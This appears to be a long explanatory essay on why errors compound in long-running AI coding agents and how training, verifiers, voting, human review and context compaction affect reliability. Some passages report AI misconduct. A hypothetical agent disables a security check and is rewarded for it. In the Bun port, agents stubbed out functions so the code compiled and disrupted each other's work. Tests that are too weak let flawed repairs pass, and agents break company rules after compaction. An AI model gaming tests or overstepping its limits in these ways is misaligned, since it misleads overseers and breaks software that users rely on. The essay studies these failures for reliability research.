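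The recoverability bound in the section on compounding errors applies only if the learner has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. DAgger can find such a policy in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length, as long as some available policy can handle all the situations DAgger has collected.

This method takes a lot of the expert's time. Fifteen rounds of the racing game take about 15,000 steering decisions, and for Mario the expert was a planning program. An engineer who did this for the build agent would have to read contexts up to 200 steps long and write the next command for each. The engineer's answers could also be correct but useless for training. Someone who knows about the mistyped setting would answer "fix line 14" nearly every time, while the agent, which lacks that information, needs to learn to open the log.

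### Reusing the original answer

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed as a remedy for exposure bias, needs no expert. At each step in a training text, the software randomly shows the model either the true word or one the model generated itself, and the model then has to predict the next word of the original text. The share of generated words rises during training. Bengio and colleagues used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

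*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that the method rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose half the training texts say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles". The software sometimes replaces "New" with the model's own "Los", but still counts "York" as the correct next word. If it replaces half of the first words, the model gets the best score by following "Los" with "York" a quarter of the time. If it replaces all of them, the model gets the best score by doing so half the time. More data can't fix this, because the fault is in what the training rewards. If every word were replaced, the model would learn how common each word is at each position and ignore the words before it. Huszár speculated that the method had still won a competition because training stopped before the model reached that point.

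DAgger avoids this because the expert gives a new answer for each changed situation. Reusing the old answer is harmless only if the right answer doesn't depend on what the learner did earlier. For example, Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwritten words read one letter at a time, where it raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent of letters. A "g" is still a "g" even if the system misread the letter before it. But the build agent's best next command depends heavily on what it has already done to the files.

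Huszár also proposed a different diagnosis, that the training objective is at fault. Ordinary training minimises D(P‖Q), the divergence from human text P to model text Q. This heavily penalises a model for missing things that people write, but penalises it less for producing text that nobody would write. He argued that D(Q‖P) would suit a text generator better because it penalises implausible text more. But calculating it requires the probability of the model's text under P, which a finite collection of human writing can't provide.

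### A teacher that grades every token

A stronger language model can supply the missing probabilities. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a text and a teacher model computes how probable each of the student's tokens was. Each token gets the score

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the score is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token in that context. Averaged over the student's texts, this score is −D(Q‖P), where P is now the teacher's distribution instead of the human one.

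Agarwal and colleagues described an early version in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In one test, the students had the same size and design as their teacher, which solved 20.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The students solved more, and those that trained on their own text solved the most.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that began each wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

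The teacher reads the same context as the student, including the student's mistakes. It may discourage the build agent from writing the note about the library, but once the note is there, the teacher may be as likely as the student to choose another library upgrade. The student can learn to recover from its mistakes only if the teacher is good at recovering from them.

On-policy distillation takes little compute if a good teacher model already exists. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers for a student that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions and scored 55.0 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. In the lab's own replication, on-policy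 distillation raised a student's score from 60 to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimates, by extending a trend line, that copying more of the teacher's solutions would have taken about two million prompts to reach the same score.

In another experiment, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. This suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that the savings come from letting the student skip that search once a teacher has found one.

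It is less clear what the student learns from the grades. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that teacher and student differ 3.5 times as much on style as on mathematical content, which means much of the training goes into copying the teacher's style. Their method for correcting this scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on mathematics. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that got about equally good results after replacing the teacher's grades with a fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student in that study probably improved by avoiding its own unlikely choices, without learning much from the teacher, though this alone could still reduce drift.

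On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher's exact probabilities, which the developers of closed models may not provide. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a variant that uses only the teacher's text to judge what the student has written.

### Rewarding whole runs

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result, not an expert or a teacher. In GRPO, a widely used version, the agent attempts the same task several times and a verifier scores each attempt. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The contexts all come from the current model, so little self-induced shift remains on the training tasks. This training may also be why the Qwen3 thinking models didn't copy their own mistakes in the running-sum experiment.

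But the score, a pass or a fail, gives at most one bit of information about a run in which the build agent writes about 20,000 tokens. Training on that score therefore penalizes the good steps in a failed repair and rewards a pointless library upgrade in a successful one.

An agent also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

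1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right, and can't recover from a wrong one, completes 13 percent of its 200-step repairs. About 68 percent of its groups would then be useful. On a 1,000-step task, only about one group in 2,900 would contain a success. Developers therefore can't just give an agent much longer tasks and wait for it to learn. They have to find tasks it already completes some of the time, or supply a more detailed training signal.

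Chen and colleagues describe several attempts at the second option. Some assign credit to segments of a run, and others train a separate model to score each step. One influential project needed 800,000 human labels to train a model that scores steps in mathematical reasoning, so newer work tries to produce the scores automatically. In one comparison of training recipes for agents that use tools, smaller models benefited from extra exploration and rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, dense rewards. Chen and colleagues also describe MemPO, which uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent what to keep and what to summarise. The agent trains on its own summaries, so contexts that result from compaction become more familiar too.

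### Practising corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained models to correct their own answers without outside feedback. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second answers were right 4.4 percentage points more often than its first. It fixed 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5 percent before training. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 percent to 1.4 percent, so the model mostly learned to leave correct work alone. Coding agents could benefit from learning this too, since five runs in the study by Kim and colleagues reached the exact solution and then lost it.

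Kumar and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. The model trained on pairs was nearly as good at repairing faulty programs it was given, but it became worse at correcting its own than it had been before the training. This is fairly direct evidence that practice on mistakes it didn't make doesn't prepare a model to correct its own. However, the experiments are two years old and allowed only one correction, so they provide little evidence about a 200-step run.

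### Comparisons on coding agents

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the shift that premise 1 describes. The researchers took two student models that had learned to fix software by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let the students and Claude attempt the same 10 problems 50 times each. Another model converted the context at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers could calculate how far the students' contexts were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of Claude's runs stayed close to each other, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But two equally good engineers who work differently would also drift apart by this measure, so the distance doesn't show how much harm the shift does.

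To reduce the shift, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each run and had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed all tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. With 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary expert runs, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 39 percent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. With only ordinary expert runs, 2,000 of them, it solved about 34 percent, or 23 fewer problems.

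Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the two models more finely, choosing at random at each turn whether to carry out the teacher's action or the student's. The student's action became more likely to be chosen as training went on. The teacher gave its preferred action at every turn, and the student trained on those answers. The table shows how many of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems two small students solved after different kinds of training.

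| Training | Who acts in the training runs | What the student learns from | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Pass or fail | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | Both | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
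| DAgger | Both, turn by turn | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement came from plain imitation. DAgger added another 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one, or about 20 and 30 problems. The reinforcement learning row isn't a fair test of that method, because those students trained on only 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student disagreed with the teacher in contexts the student had created. When the student only imitated the teacher, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as the student trained on more of the teacher's work. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

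On-policy distillation improved more slowly than DAgger at first. Li and colleagues think a weak student's early runs go wrong so quickly that the teacher ends up grading situations the student can't recover from. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that a student's own runs can leave much of the available advice unused, and gets better results on agent benchmarks by adding runs from the teacher. All three studies favour mixing the student's runs with the teacher's.

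Including a context in the training data doesn't by itself make it safe, and training a model on its own runs without any correction can even be harmful. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs, it performed much worse. When they used the mixed runs but included the student's part in the training, the student solved 31.8 percent of the problems, compared with 40 percent for the best mixture. Thinking Machines Lab found that Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after ordinary training on its own answers. The lab suggests that this happens because every finite batch of answers differs a little from the model's usual behaviour. Training on one batch therefore shifts the model slightly, and the remaining answers then come from an earlier version of it.

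### Does training in one domain harm others?

Reinforcement learning might make an agent better at the tasks it practises and worse at others. Chen and colleagues cite one case where training a model to search made it worse at following instructions. They treat this as a warning rather than a general rule, because the effect depends heavily on the reward and the environment.

Thinking Machines Lab, however, cites research in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than off-policy training. In the lab's own experiment, off-policy training on internal company documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the company from 18 to 43 percent but cut its score on an instruction-following test from 85 to 45 percent. When chat examples made up 30 percent of the data, the model scored 36 percent on company questions and 79 percent on instruction following. The lab then used on-policy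 distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the scores to 41 and 83 percent.

The general claim is therefore too strong. Reinforcement learning can damage other skills, but so can ordinary training, and developers can repair at least some of the damage if they notice it, which requires testing the skills they weren't trying to improve. The document experiment used a small model and one test of instruction following, so we can't infer from it how a large agent changes when its developers train it for months on software alone.

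### What the training runs leave out

Long runs are the most obvious gap. DAgger's guarantee applies to tasks of the length it trained on. In the study by Lauffer and colleagues, the expert always took over by turn 30, but the students' contexts kept moving away from the expert's after that. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation at an earlier stage of training, with continuations of at most 512 tokens, which the build agent writes in about five steps. A longer run may still be familiar, since step 400 may involve the same kinds of log and edit as step 40. But some things, such as a summary of many earlier summaries, occur only in long runs.

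It is harder to judge whether training helps with unfamiliar tools. In both coding studies, the students improved on new software problems, so training doesn't have to include the exact task. But each study used the same harness for training and testing, so neither shows what happens when the commands are new. A company with its own internal tools could train the agent on them, but this may cost too much. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can retrain a large agent for every deployment, so they train a small separate model to examine runs that have gone off course.

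Rare situations may not come up in training at all, and this problem can get worse as an agent improves. The agent gets into trouble less often, so its newest runs contain fewer examples of recovery. DAgger keeps the examples from its early rounds, when the agent got into trouble more often, but agents trained only on their latest runs may get worse at recovering.

The last gap comes from tests that miss bad habits, not from unfamiliar contexts. Some of the runs that Lauffer and colleagues collected passed every test even though the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These runs made up less than 4 percent of the larger student's training data, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40 to 36.4 percent. Weak tests can reward worse habits than repetition. In one manual check that Chen and colleagues cite, 31 percent of the repairs that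 passed on SWE-bench did so only because the tests were too weak.

If the build agent switches off the untested security check and the software builds, reinforcement learning will reward the run as a success and make the agent more likely to do it again. More practice would only strengthen the habit, in a context the agent knows well.

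## Catching and correcting errors while the system runs

Even a well-trained agent will make some mistakes. A harness can check each step as it happens and have the agent redo the bad ones. Simple arithmetic suggests that these checks can help a great deal, though premise 6 is that they won't be enough either.

### How much a check can help

Suppose the build agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong and can't recover from a wrong one. By the horizon formula, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If a verifier catches 90 percent of the mistakes and the harness repairs them, only 0.1 percent of steps end up wrong, and the horizon rises to about 690 steps.

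Voting can do even better. The harness asks three copies of the model for the next action and takes the one that at least two of them choose. If each copy is wrong with probability e and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.01, this is about 0.03 percent, which gives a horizon of about 2,300 steps. Nobody has to know the right answer, but the agent needs three times as much computation.

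A verifier can reject some good work and still be useful if a new attempt takes little time and compute. Suppose 1 percent of the steps an agent attempts are wrong, and the verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong steps and rejects 5 percent of right ones. If the agent tries again after each rejection, about 0.11 percent of accepted steps are wrong, and the agent makes about six extra attempts per 100 steps. This only works if the harness checks each action before carrying it out or can undo it afterwards.

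The calculation for voting also assumes that the copies make different mistakes. They have the same training and read the same context, so a misleading log may cause the same error in all three. In the table, each copy is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but all three make some of those mistakes together.

| Check | Steps still wrong | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps |
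| Verifier repairs 90% of mistakes | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| Majority of three, no shared mistakes | 0.03% | 2,326 steps |
| Majority of three, a tenth shared | 0.12% | 558 steps |
| Majority of three, half shared | 0.51% | 136 steps |
| Majority of three, all shared | 1% | 69 steps |

If the copies share even a tenth of their mistakes, the horizon falls by about three quarters. Adding more copies can't raise it above 693 steps, because every copy makes the shared mistakes.

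### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system got every one right.

A separate model call chose each move. The model received the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the position that would follow. Only that move and position carried over to the next call, so the model never read its earlier reasoning.

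For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At that rate, a lead of two votes would give a 35 percent chance of getting the whole puzzle right. A lead of three, which they used, would raise that to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

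The run took at least three answers per move, or more than three million. To keep the cost down, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move but would have cost much more overall. Dividing the work into single moves also saved money, because answers containing whole sequences of moves rarely match. By their formula, having each call produce 1,000 moves at a 1 percent error rate would cost about 23,000 times as much.

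The system also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. Discarding the flagged answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes. The paper prints two wrong answers for that move, and in both the model misread which disk was on top of a peg.

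The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. In this puzzle, the model had a complete procedure to follow, alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. Each move had one right answer, so the software could count identical votes, and the researchers could test the model on sample moves before paying for the full run. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

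A software repair has no such procedure. Nobody can tell the build agent in advance which file to open at step 12, and two good diagnoses may use different words. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which models also decide how to divide the task, and it solved 95 percent of multiplications of two six-digit numbers. That is a start, but multiplication has a single right answer that a program can check.

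### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting raises the error rate on a step that a model usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 copies is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the solution strategy and had them make each move in a separate call, with voting much like that of Meyerson and colleagues. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13, although the largest takes only 195 moves. It was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. By the next vote, the model had no record of how it had reached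 the current position, so it couldn't go back and correct the mistake.

When the votes disagree, the system gives the model more context. The model then predicts eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the software combines these predictions in a new vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without further checks.

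Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixed group of models might share fewer mistakes than several copies of one model. Pushkin and Abbé didn't test such a group.

### Having the model reread its own work

A model that rereads its own work can correct mistakes, but it can also spoil steps that were right. Suppose the build agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong, and rereading fixes half of these and spoils 1 percent of the right ones. The error rate then rises to about 1.5 percent. Rereading would lower the error rate only if it spoiled fewer than about one in 200 right steps. An agent that makes few mistakes therefore needs a high threshold for changing its work.

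Chen and colleagues cite work showing that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside evidence. Training can help, and Kumar and colleagues used it to teach models to leave correct answers alone. Models trained to reason also go back over their work as they write, but this doesn't always help. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking the running total. By contrast, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 did better on the hardest moves when they had to predict the next eight moves. The researchers suggest that a wrong move leads to later contradictions, which give the model a reason to revise it.

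Rereading misses mistakes that are consistent with everything else in the context, such as the build agent's note about the library.

### Asking a second model

A second model that starts without the first model's notes is less likely to accept the same false belief. It still misses mistakes that look right to both models, and it can't supply a fact that neither has. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewers built on the same model as the agent were hardly better than chance at telling good repairs from bad ones.

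A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, but it may also share some, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. Suppose a reviewer can't recognise half of the build agent's mistakes and catches 90 percent of the rest. This reviewer raises the horizon only from 69 to about 126 steps, even though it looks excellent when judged on the mistakes it can recognise.

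### Running tests

The result of a program test doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but the test misses whatever its writers didn't think to check, such as the security setting that the build agent switched off.

Programs can also check an agent's theories. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), a model must record a prediction before it acts. A program compares the prediction with what happens before accepting the model's theory as tested. Arjmandi points out that a wrong theory can still pass if the test doesn't distinguish it from the right one. For example, the build agent might predict that upgrading the library will change the error message, but the message might change because the upgrade broke something else.

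Arjmandi ran the system 52 times on games from ARC-AGI-3, and it never completed a level, so an agent can test its beliefs carefully and still not find out how to win.

### Bringing in a person

A person can notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem even when every test passes, but someone has to decide how often to interrupt the work for review. Suppose the reviewer always spots a mistake and the harness then returns the files to their last approved state. The build agent has to complete 200 correct steps and gets 1 percent of its steps wrong.

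| Steps between reviews | Average steps worked | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,493 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 331 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 221 | 22 |

A person who reviews the agent's work every 50 steps spends less time than one who waits until the end, because the agent has to redo far less. Reviewing every 10 steps saves a little more computing but takes more than three times as many reviews.

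Reviewers miss errors, especially if they read only the agent's own progress report. An engineer who reads "upgrading the outdated library" has no reason to look at the build script. Reviewers may also lack the time or knowledge to judge a large change, and they will miss an error that has no visible effect yet. And if the agent deletes the only copy of the source code at step 20, a review at step 50 is too late. The harness should therefore pause for approval before running any command that nobody can undo, even if the rest of the work is reviewed later.

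### Choosing what the model reads next

A harness can also prevent new mistakes by removing old ones from the context. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that what the harness keeps can matter a great deal.

A fresh session removes the most earlier text, because the model sees only a description of the current state. In most of their tests, Pushkin and Abbé got better results with a new call for every move than when they let the model make as many moves as it could before restarting. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles. It often got through a difficult move if it had already made some correct moves in the same answer, but failed if it had to start with the difficult move. So a model's own text can improve its next step if that text is correct. A fresh session also can't fix an error in the description it starts from.

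A sliding window, which worked well in the running-sum experiment, can discard the user's original instructions.

Written notes let an agent keep information outside its context and read it again later, but a false note lasts as long as a true one. The build agent's note about the library would do even more damage in a permanent file that every new session reads.

Arjmandi stored the agent's plan outside the model and used code to make the agent consult it. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store, but its abandonment score without it was 1.00, the worst possible. In the runs without the store, the software worked out a plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so it isn't surprising that the agent departed from it. The result also comes from one game, with three runs for each version, and one of the runs without the store produced no score.

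### What compaction leaves out

When a harness compacts an agent's context, the summary needs to preserve what the agent is doing, but it can easily leave out an instruction that hasn't come up lately.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after their context is compacted, using seven models and nine tasks. In each test, the context contained a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company or never spending more than $100. After a lot of other work, the agent received a request that would break the rule. No agent broke a rule when the whole history was still in the context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30 percent of the tests. The rate was 59 percent for the two worst models and zero for the best.

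A second comparison suggests that the missing rule causes the failures. Agents never broke a rule when the summary kept it, but they broke it 38 percent of the time when the summary left it out. Chen used a language model to judge whether the summary had kept the rule, and a simpler keyword search gave a similar result. Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rules in 60 percent of tests when the summary left out the rule, and in none when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rules when given the full, long context, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

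The model that writes the summary can affect rule-following more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule after reading its own summaries, but did so 53 percent of the time after reading DeepSeek's. A company that tests only how well its agent follows instructions could therefore miss violations caused by the summaries.

Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models learn to respect many of those norms in training, whereas a spending limit at one company exists only in the context. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent. Violations rose further with repeated compaction, reaching 78 percent after four rounds.

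This could cause the build agent to lose an instruction not to touch the company's live servers. The agent is more likely to keep its note about the library, because that note describes the current work.

Chen's remedy stores each rule separately and copies it word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of similar requests that the rules allowed. Keeping the oldest message also worked, while a sliding window that dropped it led to violations in 38 percent of tests.

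The tests were small simulations that deliberately compressed the history heavily, so the 30 percent figure doesn't measure how often working agents break rules. But Chen found the same problem in several existing agent frameworks, in tests of 20 runs each. Copying rules also works only if someone can state them clearly, which is harder for an expectation such as "don't annoy our biggest customer."

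### Removing errors faster than they build up

Whether checks can keep a long run on course depends on how fast they remove mistakes. Let x be the number of uncorrected mistakes. At each step, the agent adds b new ones on average, each existing mistake leads to c more, and the checks remove a share r of those that exist. Then

x(t+1) = (1 + c − r) · x(t) + b

This is the earlier model of drift, with a = 1 + c − r. If r is greater than c, the number of mistakes levels off at

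b / (r − c)

Suppose the agent makes one new mistake every 100 steps (b = 0.01) and each uncorrected mistake leads to another after 50 steps on average (c = 0.02). If the checks remove 5 percent of existing mistakes at each step, the number of uncorrected mistakes settles at an average of one third. If they remove 3 percent, it settles at one. At 2 percent, the checks remove mistakes only as fast as existing mistakes cause new ones, so the total grows by one every 100 steps. Below 2 percent, it grows exponentially.

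Once errors start to build up, a stable loop therefore has to remove them faster than it introduces them. It also has to catch them before they cause permanent damage, since a loop that makes few errors on average can still delete a database. The share of errors removed, r, can fall during a run. If agents produce 100 changes a day and an engineer can review only 40, the engineer will remove a shrinking share of the mistakes.

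*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, drift lowered task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent and three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5 percent. These figures depend on how Rath modelled the agents. They can help us choose what to measure, but we can't use them to determine how fast real agents drift or whether the countermeasures work.

The rates also differ between kinds of mistakes. Suppose the build agent's tests quickly remove nine tenths of its mistakes but can't detect the rest, which cause no further errors. For these undetected mistakes, r and c are both zero, so they build up at one per 1,000 steps. On average, a 200-step run ends with 0.2 of them and a 2,000-step run with two.

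## How far agents now run without human direction

If the argument is right, a system can't direct itself reliably for long. Agents now attempt tasks that take people hours or days, so we can check this against their results. The comparison depends on how often an agent has to succeed to count as reliable, and on how much direction people still give it.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of more than a hundred tasks by how long each takes a skilled person. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

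| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 (release) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 (release) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 (release) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 (release) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (release) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, since GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the newer one. But these differences are small compared with the overall growth of about eight doublings in three years. If every mistake caused the task to fail, as the horizon formula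 assumes, agents would now make less than 1/250 as many mistakes per hour of human work as GPT-4 did.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If that is right, premise 6 has been getting weaker, because developers have found ways to reduce errors or help agents recover from them.

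METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. Half of all attempts fail at that horizon, which is too many for most work. The model's 80% horizon is only 3 hours 6 minutes. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, these two values imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes at most. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The four-minute figure is therefore a rough extrapolation, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate.

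A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short, separate tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR, for example, would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome also depended heavily on the task in the repeated attempts that Nguyen and Fithian analysed.

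METR's staff set each agent's task, software scores the result, and people then review runs that look like cheating. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when METR judges their work as a whole. So METR's time horizon measures how well an agent carries out a goal that someone else has spelled out, which takes less autonomy than choosing its own next assignment.

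### Eleven days of work on Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Jarred Sumner wanted to translate Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked on the translation at once, and after 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms.

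The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates the work would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result, but in July Willison (2026) found independent signs that Claude Code was running on the new version.

Sumner chose the goal and the method. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, had it write down the rules, and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. He then ran about 50 loops, each for one kind of work, such as translating files or fixing compiler errors. In a typical loop, one copy of the model wrote code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it.

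Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the loops, and sometimes had to change them. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of the model began to interfere with each other's work by running commands that hid or discarded changes to the shared files. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't do what it was meant to do. He gave the reviewers a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

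The Bun port isn't an example of an agent directing itself for 11 days, because no single context had to hold the whole project and a person corrected the process when it went wrong. The task was also unusually easy to check, since the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million separate checks. Ronacher found that loops do well on this kind of work.

Still, the port is strong evidence that errors in a long automated project don't have to get out of control. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and the agents worked through them. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

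Some mistakes got past every check. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, the code contained a temporary value and a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary value stayed, and it cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. In another, a necessary command ran in the version that developers use for testing but was missing from the version that users install.

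### Office work with missing information

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer work that is harder to specify. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, collecting receipts from an email account, matching them to bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. An email that arrives during the work changes the claim, and some documents are inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about them.

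The benchmark's designers set the goals, and programs do most of the scoring, with an average of about 27 checks per task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, but nobody steps in when the agent goes wrong.

When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. It earned 54.8 percent of the available points, averaging about 43 percent on the tasks it didn't complete. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed between 20 and 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

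These scores look low next to METR's results, in which even the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the tests differ. METR gives agents clear and complete instructions, while *OSWorld 2.0* leaves some of the necessary information for them to find in old files or provides it halfway through the task. *OSWorld 2.0* also counts a task as incomplete if the agent misses a single detail.

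Length does seem to make these tasks harder, as premise 3 predicts, but agents also failed about four out of five of the short ones. The researchers report that agents were good at individual actions such as clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. Some of these failures could come from drift. Others, such as never opening the old report, would leave an agent without a fact it needs even if it handled its own text well.

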